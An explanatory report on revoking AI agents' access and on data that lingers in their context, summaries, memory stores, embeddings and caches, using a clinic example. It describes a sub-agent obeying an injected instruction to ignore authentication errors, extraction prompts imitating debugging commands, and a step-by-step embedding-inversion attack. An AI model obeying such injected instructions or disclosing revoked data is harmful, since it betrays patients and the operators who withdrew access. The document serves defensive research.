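| Lazy checking | rate × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 | 305 |
| Eager revocation | rate × network delay | 500 | 5 |
| Call limit | *n* | 50 | 50 |

The simulated results match the formulas exactly, but this mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulated agent always makes 100 calls a tick. The match for lazy checking also depends on using a network delay of one tick in the prediction, while the scenario specifies five. A delay of five ticks would give a prediction of 2,800 calls instead of 2,400.

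Parakhin recommends call limits for any agent that makes more than about ten calls a second, because the limit holds however fast the agent works. For the clinic's agent, though, eager revocation does better as long as the notice arrives. The ranking of the methods also changed between Parakhin's scenarios. In a simulated bank with slower agents, eager revocation let through 15 calls on average, a lease 30, a call limit 32 and lazy checking 35. In a third scenario, where the system revoked an agent automatically after a burst of unusual activity, lazy checking let through 11 calls, a call limit 16 and eager revocation 108.

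A call limit alone can leave a slow agent with access for a long time. An agent that makes five calls a day with a 50-call token could keep working for ten days. In the simulated bank, permissions with a call limit lasted up to 37 ticks on average after revocation, compared with 20 for the lease. The clinic could avoid this by giving each token both a call limit and an expiry time.

The limit also applies to each permission separately, so with a limit of 50, an agent with five tools could make 250 calls. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent might choose the most harmful calls, and 50 messages to the wrong patients would be a serious breach. A lower limit reduces the possible damage but requires more renewals. Lowering it from 50 to ten means that one call in ten involves a renewal, instead of one in 50.

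### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the sub-agents it has started. Deochake gives the example of a programming agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. When the main agent begins to introduce security flaws, the operator shuts it down, but each sub-agent has its own one-hour token and keeps publishing faulty code.

Deochake's solution is a credential that works only while the main agent keeps renewing it. Every ten seconds, the main agent signs a short statement of the current time period, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents. A sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to each call and signs the call with its own key. The service verifies both signatures, confirms that the sub-agent belongs to this main agent, and rejects the call if the heartbeat is too old. The service needs only a clock and a saved copy of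 the main agent's public key to do this.

To revoke all the sub-agents at once, the operator stops the heartbeats. Nobody has to notify the services, so the revocation works even if the network between them and the operator has failed. The time it takes is limited by:

longest access after shutdown = maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

The sub-agents lose access within 41 seconds if the maximum age is 30 seconds, the interval is 10 seconds and the clock error is 1 second.

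Deochake tested a faster setting, with a limit of 20 seconds, on five agents running GPT-4o-mini. After the main agent stopped, the sub-agents made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake observed. The sub-agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so by Parakhin's formula the one-hour tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. In another test, a sub-agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It followed the instruction, but the service refused all ten of its calls.

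Deochake describes the 40-second limit as a 90-fold improvement, based on a comparison with a token that lasts an hour. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

The method also depends on accurate clocks. In Deochake's tests, a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted calls for 70 seconds after the shutdown. A service whose clock is fast refuses legitimate agents too soon. Lost heartbeats can also make services refuse legitimate agents, as if they had been revoked, but in a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services refused only 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Anyone who steals the main agent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator would then have to contact every service to replace the saved public key.

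Revoking a single sub-agent's access is harder. The main agent can stop sending it heartbeats, but all the sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so an excluded one could presumably keep working if it got a copy from another.

### A revocation that arrives but has no effect

Eager revocation depends on a notice reaching every place that accepts the token. A large organisation may have many gateways that check agents' calls, and they often save permissions to avoid looking them up each time. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation notice into six stages:

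1. The authorization server records the revocation.
2. It puts a signed notice in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and saves it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the revoked permission and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a fixed observation period.

An administrator cannot safely assume that revocation is complete once the notice has reached the fourth stage. Liu and colleagues showed this with a system of eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and saved the notice, but the four disconnected gateways did not receive it. These gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls made with the revoked permission, and each of the 112 created a file or a database row. The same thing happened in all 30 repetitions and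 on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

The share of calls that got through does not measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to those four gateways. The experiment does show that the sender cannot detect this failure from acknowledgements alone, since a working system and a broken one produce identical records up to the fourth stage.

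Liu and colleagues also tested this with an agent that used GPT-4.1 mini to choose its own actions. The agent worked on ten tasks involving files and databases, and they revoked its permission after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the notice got stuck at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed something. The agent succeeded in only four of the test's 60 runs, so the result is better evidence of what a stale permission allows than of what a capable agent would do with it.

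Adding a second delivery route does not necessarily fix this. Keycloak, the open-source identity server used in the experiments, can also let receivers collect notices themselves. But once a receiver acknowledges a notice, Keycloak counts it as delivered and stops holding it for collection. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation could pause an agent's high-impact calls until every gateway has confirmed the revocation, or send those calls through an online check. At the clinic, the agent might be allowed to look up appointment times during the wait but not to send messages.

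Even confirmations from every gateway do not cover the last stage. The researchers wrote eight test cases, and the revocation was complete in only one. A rule that relied on the receiver's saved copy wrongly counted the other seven as complete. A rule that relied on the gateways' confirmations wrongly counted five as complete, including cases in which a forbidden action had already taken effect and a late confirmation could not undo it.

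### Delegation chains

When agents delegate to other agents, the clinic also has to work out whose permissions a revocation should affect. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a traveller who authorises a coordinating agent, Atlas, to plan a $5,000 holiday. Atlas authorises another agent, Skyway, to reserve flights for up to $1,500. Each agent's token refers to the one it came from, so an airline can follow the chain back to the traveller and confirm that no agent has passed on more authority than it received. If the traveller revokes Atlas's permission, the airline will refuse Skyway too if it checks the whole chain, but not if it checks only Skyway's own token.

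The simplest rule is that revoking an agent's access also revokes the access of every agent below it. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a trusted program called the kernel creates every sub-agent and issues its credentials. A sub-agent can have only part of its parent's permissions, for no longer than the parent has them. When the operator revokes a parent, the kernel invalidates all its descendants in one step.

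Revocation can remove too much access. Suppose Dr Lund and Dr Okafor both authorise the same messaging agent. If the clinic revokes Dr Lund's authorisation, the agent should still be able to send messages for Dr Okafor. *VERA* (2026) revokes a single delegation and leaves the agent active if it has another valid source of permission. PostgreSQL similarly lets people keep a privilege that they also received from someone else.

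To apply this rule, the clinic needs to know how each agent got its permissions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that authorises one agent, which authorises a second to export some data. In a second version, the organisation has also authorised the second agent directly. In both versions, the second agent schedules an export, and the organisation then revokes the first agent's permission. The export should fail in the first version and go ahead in the second. Before the revocation, a list of who may do what is the same in both versions, so the system has to keep a record of the grants themselves, or something equivalent.

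Choi and colleagues calculate how much information this takes. If nobody ever revokes anything, a list of the authorised agents is enough, which for ten agents and one permission is ten yes-or-no facts. With revocation, the system may have to distinguish histories that differ in 45 separate yes-or-no facts, even though the agents can reach each other through the same delegations in all of them. The general formula for *N* agents is:

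hidden yes-or-no facts ≥ *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

This record contains very little data, but an organisation can easily lose it by deleting grants when they end or by storing only current permissions. The organisation could make the record smaller by letting each agent receive a permission from only one source at a time, but then the messaging agent could not have separate authorisations from Dr Lund and Dr Okafor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping separate states for suspended and retired agents, so that revoking an agent's access does not delete its records.

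A language model should not keep this record in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested four models on pairs of histories that led to the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after a revocation. When the models had only a short extract of the events, they got both decisions right in at most two of 16 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the correct decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The second result shows only that the models could usually follow a decision they were given, but that is what access control requires of them.

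### Work already under way

In all the cases so far, the agent still has to make a call after the revocation. The message to Ben may not need one. If the agent's software is holding the message and will contact the messaging company at 15:00, the company can refuse the call because the clinic has revoked the token. But if the agent handed the message over at 11:00, with instructions to send it at 15:00, the company already has the text, the telephone number and the time, and can send the message without checking the agent's token again.

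Other kinds of work can also continue after the agent's original token is revoked. The agent may have used the token to obtain a second credential for a sub-agent, with its own expiry date. It may have set up a weekly job or asked a service to run a program whenever a new patient registers. A booking system may be holding a reservation that another program will confirm.

The clinic could ask the messaging company to cancel Ben's message, if it knows about the message and the company allows cancellation. It would be safer for the clinic to keep scheduled messages in its own queue and check each one against current permissions just before handing it to the company. Ben's message would then get its last check at 15:00 instead of 11:00.

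Stopping the agent's program does not replace these checks. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six popular software frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan used tiny programs that contained no language model and recorded exactly when an action took effect.

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) could finish its action after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, this happened even with a type of tool that stopped properly in three of the Python frameworks. Time limits were also unreliable in some frameworks. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, an action could take effect after the program had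 reported a timeout, although Khan had to impose the deadline from outside for Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished. OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt, so developers would know about the problem in advance.

Pausing an agent for human approval can also fail. Suppose the agent asks a receptionist to approve moving Ben's appointment and, in the same step, texts him the new time. The framework pauses for the receptionist's answer, but the text goes out while she is deciding. Khan found this problem in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval took effect during the pause, but none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

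How often this matters depends on how often models combine actions in this way. In Khan's tests on tasks designed to encourage such combinations, GPT-4o produced them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. When Khan connected models to real frameworks, actions ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, which were all the runs where the model proposed such a combination. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem did not arise, though a prompt injection could cause it. Khan also found 13 publicly reported incidents involving actions that ran twice or continued after cancellation.

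Frameworks that spread work over several agents have similar gaps. *Airlock* (2026) compares their documented controls. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, a system asked to cancel a task will try, "but success is not guaranteed", and there is no command to cancel everything. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, an operator can cancel a group of agents, but those that have already received messages continue.

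Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before taking effect. It holds actions during an approval pause, blocks those that a person has rejected, and refuses anything from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure Khan measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if every tool goes through it. If the clinic put SoundGate between the agent and the messaging company, SoundGate could stop new messages but not those the company had accepted before the agent was cancelled.

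### Checking that an authorisation has no effects left

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to establish that a revoked authorisation can no longer cause anything new. They call the original authorisation the root and the target state root-scoped quiescence. In this state, no participating service will accept another action under the revoked root, and there is a record of each relevant action that a service accepted before it began refusing actions under that root.

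When people share an agent, cancelling one person's task may not stop every action the task started. Suppose Dr Lund and Dr Okafor have each authorised the clinic's messaging agent, and the agent has queued a message to Ben under Dr Lund's authorisation. The clinic cancels her task, revokes its token and sees that the program that started it has ended. Even though all three steps succeeded, another program can still take the message from the queue and send it. If the clinic shuts down the agent to prevent this, Dr Okafor's patients stop getting messages. If it leaves the agent running without further checks, the agent might send Dr Lund's message under Dr Okafor's authorisation, which is still valid.

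Zhu and Wang's protocol has six steps:

1. A central ledger permanently records that Dr Lund's authorisation has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to issue tokens or delegate tasks.
2. The system finds everything that depends on this authorisation, including tokens, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations. It includes Ben's message, which the agent queued for Dr Lund, but not a message to Chloe that it queued for Dr Okafor.
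3. Each service sets up a barrier that rejects any further action under Dr Lund's authorisation. The service applies it at the last moment when it decides whether an action may go ahead.
4. Each service accounts for the items on its list. It may have ended or blocked an item, let it expire, or accepted it before the barrier was in place. Work that one service has passed to another has a unique number, so that it cannot disappear between their two lists.
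5. Each service signs a report of what it found.
6. A separate program combines the reports. It returns "quiescent" if everything is accounted for, "not quiescent" if it knows of something that could still act, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns a missing answer into a positive one.

Work can continue under a different authorisation, but only after a new decision. If Dr Okafor is covering for Dr Lund, the system can move Ben's message to Dr Okafor's authorisation, as long as that authorisation is enough on its own and the message does not change. It would not be enough if the clinic had required both doctors' approval.

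The first step alone does not stop the 15:00 message. The ledger prevents new grants, but the messaging company may still act on the old one until its own barrier is in place. The barrier blocks the message if the company makes its final decision at 15:00. But if the company committed to sending it at 11:00 and makes no further check, the protocol records the message as accepted before the barrier. The protocol can then certify the clinic's system as quiescent at 13:00, and Ben still gets the message at 15:00. Zhu and Wang deliberately define quiescence to cover new decisions to act, not the delivery of actions that a service has already accepted.

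The design was tested in 17 small scenarios on a local system. In the central comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the controller cancelled it. With cancellation alone, the action still took effect in both runs. It also took effect in the one run that added a ledger entry. When the service also had a barrier, it rejected the action in both runs, and did so again after a restart and when a second program was working from outdated information.

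All 17 outcomes matched what the researchers had specified. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation. But the "actions" were harmless entries in a local file, and the tests used no real messaging company, OAuth server or job queue. The results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules and that the barrier was what stopped the late action. They do not show whether real services could provide what the protocol needs.

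Each service must be able to list everything that depends on a given authorisation, reject it at the right moment, and report honestly, which is a lot to ask of an outside company. Zhu and Wang prove that their certificate is reliable only if these and several other conditions hold, including that no action can bypass the participating services. If the messaging company provides neither a complete list nor a barrier, the answer for the whole system stays indeterminate. A permanent network failure can also leave it indeterminate. An indeterminate answer could still help the clinic, because it would identify the messaging company as the one to telephone before 15:00.

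The certificate does not cover the undoing of earlier actions or the erasure of information that an agent has already seen.

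## What stays in an agent's context and memory after access is withdrawn?

At noon the clinic deletes the agent's grant for Ben's row, and after that the key service refuses all the agent's requests for the row. But the agent read the row at eleven, and its software may have copied and condensed the contents several times since. The table lists where those copies may be and who can still access them.

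| Store | What may remain of Ben's row | Who can still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The row itself, and the agent's remarks about it | The agent, and anyone who can question it or plant instructions in what it reads |
| Summaries | A sentence or two about Ben, often mixed with other patients | Any later session that loads the summary |
| Extracted facts | Separate statements, some of them marked as out of date | Any session whose search finds them |
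| Embeddings | Numbers from which software can rebuild some of the text | Anyone who can read the index files |
| Caches | Copies of recent inputs and results, sometimes on another company's servers | The company that runs the cache, and anyone who can query it |
| Backups | All of the above, as they were on the day of the backup | Anyone who can restore the backup |

### The current context

The row may soon leave the context, because many programs send the model only the most recent messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* uses a short conversation with GPT-4.1 nano to show why dropping the row from the context does not remove the information. The model receives only the last five messages each time. The user writes the odd-numbered messages and the model writes the even-numbered ones.

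1. In message 1, the user mentions living in Paris.
2. To write message 4, the model receives messages 1 to 3, and its reply reflects the user's location.
3. To write message 8, the model receives messages 3 to 7. Message 1 has gone, but message 4 is still there, and message 8 again gives away where the user lives.

Message 8 will stay in the context for the model's next two replies, and either reply can repeat the location. At the clinic, Ben's row could drop out of the context by half past eleven while the model's replies keep repeating a remark such as "Ben needs an early slot because of his insulin".

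The paper counts a message as affected if the original, or any affected message, was in its context. Under this rule, if the software always includes the previous exchange in the context, deleting one message means deleting every later one. A running summary has the same effect, because anything the model writes with the summary in its context depends on everything the summary covers. Most of those later messages probably contain nothing about Ben, but the clinic would have to check.

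Commercial chatbots can also keep using information that a user has deleted or asked them to forget. In August 2026, a user told Google's Gemini that they lived in Paris, asked about rivers, swimming and museums, and then deleted the messages that named the city, but replies about the Seine and the Louvre remained. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini wrote that their preferred location was Paris. ChatGPT brought up a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its list of saved memories and said it would not retain it, then referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. These single demonstrations show that such failures happen in real products, but not how often.

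Asking the model to forget a fact hardly helps. The paper reports a test that used a series of personal facts about each of 100 invented people. After a request to delete one of the facts, GPT-4.1 nano could still answer a question about it 96% of the time, and GPT-5 nano 98.5% of the time. Without any memory of the conversation, they answered correctly 1% and 1.7% of the time. On a second set of longer facts, GPT-5 nano's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the deletion requests, possibly because each request repeated the fact.

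Software can also search the history for messages similar to the deleted one and remove those too. In a test on 20 of the invented people, a broad search left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable, but the model could no longer answer 14% of the questions about other facts. With a still broader search, it could answer only about a quarter of those questions. A record of which messages went into which context allows more precise deletion, and the paper presents a system based on one.

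### Summaries

A summary remains after the session in which the agent read the row. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model reveals from such a summary after the original record is deleted. They built pairs of agents that were identical except that one had received a secret code and the other a neutral message. The software combined each agent's records into a summary, then deleted the record containing the code or neutral message. Finally, the researchers asked each agent for the code. Any difference between the two must come from the earlier exposure, because a model cannot have learned the code elsewhere and is very unlikely to guess it.

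The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and two sets of 200 secrets. A single question recovered 68% of the secrets in one set and 64% in the other from agents that had seen them, and none from agents that had not. When the memory contained only individual records and no summary, deleting the record reduced recovery to zero.

These percentages depend heavily on the experiment's design. The "summary" was the text of all the records joined together, so the secret was certain to survive in it. The model received the whole summary with each question, and the experiment measured how often a small model would repeat the secret in the required format. The researchers did not test agents whose records remained intact, so the figures do not show what share of normal recall survives deletion.

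A second experiment is more informative because no complete copy of the secret survived. Each secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. The memory stored these parts as three separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the set of codes. When the number was missing, they never recovered a complete code, but they usually still revealed the region and the word. Similarly, a clinic that searches its agent's memory for Ben's full name and diagnosis could miss a note with his initials and another with his prescription.

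Blocking the agent from writing the secret back into memory did not help much, because the old summary was still stored there. In one set of 76 cases where Qwen had revealed the secret, a new session revealed it again in 64 when nothing new had been saved, and in all 76 when the agent had saved its answer. For the other two models, saving the answer made little consistent difference.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used summaries written by a model. They hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories and stored the histories as the user's original messages, as key personal facts, or as one-sentence summaries of each session. They then tried to extract the codes with direct questions, indirect questions and requests that imitated a developer's debugging command.

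Summarising alone removed many codes. On average, Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes when working from the original messages and 29% when working from the key facts. Its score on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern.

The deletion test was smaller, with 50 chat histories. When the software deleted a code only from the original messages, the models could still extract it from the derived memories about 20% of the time. For Gemma with key facts, the rate was 21% with or without the deletion. So about 20% of the codes had reached the derived memories, and deleting them from the original messages removed none from those memories. The rate fell to zero when the software also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, deleted the code from the summaries, or replaced it there with "[REDACTED]".

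### What synthetic secrets and small models can show

Invented codes make it easy to tell where a disclosure came from. Chen and colleagues' codes had about 5.6 billion possible values, so a model that produced the right one had almost certainly got it from the memory. But a model might correctly guess a real fact, such as a patient's diabetes, from the patient's age and appointments.

However, summarizing affects random codes and ordinary facts differently. In a separate check of Chen and colleagues' results, when the software stored key facts instead of full messages, Gemma's recall barely changed for facts it could paraphrase but fell for facts that depended on exact wording. The 20% figure may therefore be too low for a fact like Ben's diagnosis, which a summary can preserve without the exact wording.

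Scoring by exact match can also hide disclosures. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, two models got an official score of zero because they put their answers in a field the scoring program didn't read. One model's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases, and the other's in 78. A clinic that tests its own agent should read the replies as well as the scores.

A model's size affects how easily someone can extract Ben's data from a summary, but not whether the summary still contains it. A more capable model would probably be better at combining scattered clues. In the main test, Qwen never recovered a code in the 100 cases where the code's parts were spread over several records, but this may reflect the questions and the format as much as the model's limits. Models can also learn to refuse. GPT-4o-mini rejected every imitation debugging command, although it answered many of the plainer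 questions. Refusal leaves the data in memory, where a differently worded request might extract it.

The experiments show that usable copies remain after the original is deleted, but their percentages cannot be used to predict how often a particular product will leak. The clinic could get a better estimate by adapting the paired design. It would give an invented patient's record to one of two copies of its agent, revoke access, and question both.

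### Extracted facts

Some memory systems store separate facts instead of summaries and mark a fact as invalid when a newer one replaces it. They keep the old fact so that people can check what the agent knew at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether such a mark stops an agent from using the fact. Their "revoked" records are outdated policies, and nobody in the study lost permission to read anything.

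In one scenario, an old policy says a software release needs only one reviewer, and a new policy forbids releasing it with only one. The researchers loaded both policies into five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee), asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, with ten trials of each combination.

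When the researchers marked the old policy as invalid themselves, Graphiti still returned it in every scenario and ranked it above the new one. Mem0 did the same after they switched off its default filter for expired facts. Across these two configurations, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% between models and was no lower for more capable ones. The agents had little basis for telling which policy was valid, because the software gave them the text of both without the mark.

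Removing marked records before the agent saw them reduced unsafe actions to zero. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced unsafe actions only to 37.2%. A check on the agent's chosen action reduced them to 18.1%, but the researchers had given the check the text of the outdated policies, which a real system might not have.

A filter needs the memory system to mark the old policy, and the systems often failed to do so. When the researchers described the change of policy in ordinary prose, cognee, langmem and mem0 did not mark the old policy in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six, but Zep did not show the mark to the application that requested the facts.

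An agent's own notes can also get past the filter. The researchers took 356 cases in which an agent had followed the outdated policy and saved its decision as a new record in Graphiti. They then gave related tasks to new agents with the filter on. These agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases on the first task and 83.1% on the third. The filter had removed the old policy, but the saved decision remained as an unmarked current record. When Graphiti's normal process determined what to store, it kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current records, so the unsafe rate was only 7.5% on the first task and 12.8% on the third.

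This part of the study applies most directly to withdrawn access. If the clinic marks Ben's row as off limits, the software has to enforce that mark in every search of the agent's memory. Even then, a note such as "Book Ben before nine" has no mark unless the software recorded that the note came from his row.

The rate of unsafe actions does not apply to Ben's record. An agent that sees two conflicting policies may follow the wrong one, but Ben's record is probably still accurate after noon, and no newer version conflicts with it. The danger is that the agent will disclose or use data it should no longer have. An outdated policy is also outdated for everyone, while the clinic may want to withhold Ben's data from the scheduling agent but keep it available to his doctor's agent. A single valid-or-invalid mark cannot record who may read a fact, so each derived fact would need its own list of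 permitted readers.

### Embeddings

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested a 2023 method for reconstructing text from embeddings on newer embedding models. It uses two small language models that the attacker trains on millions of passages and their embeddings:

1. The first model turns the stolen embedding into a guess at the text.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of this guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
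3. The second model compares the two embeddings and revises the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps until the embeddings stop getting closer, up to five times in this study.

For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, an amount of computing that a determined attacker could easily pay for.

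The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, and many may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which are easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the result to clinical notes, and they did not measure how often the method recovered names or numbers. The figure therefore applies best to short extracted facts, which are about the same length, and much less to a whole patient record.

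According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known method of this kind needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An attacker can easily get access when a company sells the embedding model to the public. One recent method needs no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

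Adding random noise to the embeddings makes the text harder to recover but also makes searches less accurate. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, found that with even the mildest noise they tried, a search returned only 55.8% of the correct nearest matches. That noise reduced the recovered text to little better than what their software produced from pure noise. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reports promising results from a program that learns to remove the noise first, using only noisy embeddings, so noise may protect less than such tests suggest.

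### Deleted embeddings and backups

Chakraborttii and colleagues also studied what happens when someone deletes an embedding. Removing an embedding can break the links that a search follows, so many databases use soft deletion, which marks the embedding as deleted but leaves its numbers on disk.

The researchers put 5,000 embeddings into ChromaDB, a popular open-source database, and deleted 500 of them. The database no longer returned those 500, but its files stayed the same size, and the researchers could still read them all from the index file. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a search library, had no delete function. They could not read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its storage grew slightly after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the embeddings too.

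The researchers then reconstructed text from deleted embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people. They recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places, although most of the wording was wrong. To check that the information came from the deleted entries, they looked at 50 entries whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered identifying information from nine of these.

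With invented patient records, the method recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. With 100 real intensive care notes, it recovered almost nothing until the researchers trained it on clinical text, and even then the reconstructions were rough. A thief who copied Ben's embedding today might get little from it, but could keep it until better software was available.

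The attack requires access to the stored files, which someone might get through a dishonest administrator, badly configured cloud storage or a stolen backup. A backup made before the deletion worked as well as the live files, and rebuilding the index without the deleted entries does not affect such a backup.

After Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the deleted embeddings and destroyed the key, they could no longer recover anything. The process took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings. The key must be erased completely, but an ordinary SQLite database can keep a deleted key in unused parts of its file.

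In their design, the software encrypts a user's embeddings when the user asks for deletion, so last week's backup would still contain readable copies. The clinic could avoid this by encrypting its search index before each backup, as Boneh and Lipton did with files, using a separate key for each patient's embeddings. Destroying Ben's key would then make his embeddings unreadable in the backups too.

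### Caches outside the clinic's control

A cache is a temporary copy that saves a program from fetching or computing something again. An agent's software may cache search results, and the company that runs the model may cache recent inputs. Researchers have measured very little of this caching. Chen and colleagues left caches to future work, and Saleh and colleagues' benchmark does not test them.

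A case involving GitHub, a website where software developers store code in repositories, shows that such copies can remain readable after the original is withdrawn. A repository's owner can switch it from public to private at any time. Lasso (2025), a company that sells AI security products, found that Microsoft's Copilot could return content from one of Lasso's own private repositories. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*, Lasso had mistakenly left the repository public for a short time, during which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stored a copy that Copilot could read. Anyone who tried to open the repository on GitHub itself got a "page not found" error.

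TechCrunch reported that Lasso then looked for other cases by listing repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picking out those since deleted or made private, and checking whether Bing still had copies. It found data from more than 20,000 repositories belonging to over 16,000 organisations, including more than 300 passwords, keys and access tokens. Amazon, which Lasso had originally named among those affected, said the issue did not affect it.

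Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Reportedly Able to Access Cached Data from Since-Private GitHub Repositories* describes this as a partial fix and says Microsoft reportedly rated the problem as low severity.

GitHub had enforced the owners' decisions on its own site, but it had no control over Bing's copies, and many owners probably did not know they existed. An agent can create the same situation by sending Ben's row to an outside search or translation service that caches its inputs. The clinic can ask the service to clear its cache only if it knows the agent used the service.

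The owners of the exposed keys and tokens could make the cached copies useless without Microsoft's help by revoking each key or token with the service that had issued it. The clinic could do the same if its agent had leaked a password, but it has no similar way to make a copy of Ben's diagnosis useless.

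## Can keys be arranged so that revocation reaches derived copies?

If the agent's software encrypted a copy of Ben's diagnosis, the clinic could make the copy unreadable by destroying its key. But if every summary and note had its own key, someone would still have to work out which keys to destroy, and could easily miss a note such as "Book Ben before nine". *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, November 2026) describes Linera, a system that makes this search unnecessary. In Linera, software can compute the key to a summary only while it can compute the keys to everything that went into the summary. Destroying the key to Ben's row therefore also destroys the keys to every memory the agent wrote with his row in its context, and to everything it later wrote from those memories.

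### A key that can lose one of its outputs

Linera starts from a pseudorandom function, which Membrane also uses to compute row keys. If the function is puncturable, its owner can replace the secret key with one that gives the same output for every input except one and reveals nothing about the missing output. The owner then destroys the original key.

The classic way to build such a function is a tree of seeds, which are random-looking 256-bit numbers. The software picks the root seed at random, then hashes it with a 0 to get the seed below it on the left and with a 1 to get the one on the right. It repeats this at each level. The bits of an input give a path from the root, so 011 means left, right, right, and the seed at the end of the path is the output. From any seed, the software can compute all the seeds below it but no others, because nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards.

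A tree for three-bit inputs has eight seeds at the bottom. Suppose the software has given Ada's row the tag 000, Ben's 001 and Chloe's 010, and a summary of all three patients the tag 110:

```
                      root
            ┌───────────┴───────────┐
            0                       1*
      ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
      00          01*         10          11
   ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
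  000*  001   010   011   100   101   110   111
  Ada   Ben   Chloe                 summary
```

At first, the software stores only the root seed. To puncture the function at Ben's tag, it computes the three seeds marked with an asterisk, stores them and destroys the root. Seed 1 leads to the four outputs on the right, seed 01 leads to 010 and 011, and seed 000 is itself an output. From these seeds, the software can compute every output except 001. Morel (2025), in *Enhancing TreePIR for a Single-Server Setting via Resampling*, punctures the same tree at the same place, but to hide from a database server which record someone wants.

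Linera's tags have 32 bits, enough for about four billion items. Each puncture adds at most 32 seeds to the stored secret, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

### How the summary's key depends on Ben's

Linera calls anything the agent receives, such as a message or a tool result, a source. A derived memory has parents, which are the items the agent wrote it from. With *S* for the stored secret, F for the puncturable function and H for a standard function that turns its inputs into a key, much as a hash does:

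key of a source = F(*S*, its tag)

key of a derived memory = H(keys of all its parents ‖ F(*S*, its own tag))

For the clinic's summary, this gives:

summary key = H(Ada's key ‖ Ben's key ‖ Chloe's key ‖ F(*S*, 110))

At noon the clinic tells the software to forget Ben's row, and the software punctures the function at 001. It can still compute Ada's key, Chloe's key and F(*S*, 110), but it can no longer compute Ben's key, which it needs to compute the summary key. The whole summary becomes unreadable, including the sentences about Ada and Chloe. A weekly report that the agent wrote from the summary also becomes unreadable. Ada's and Chloe's own rows remain readable.

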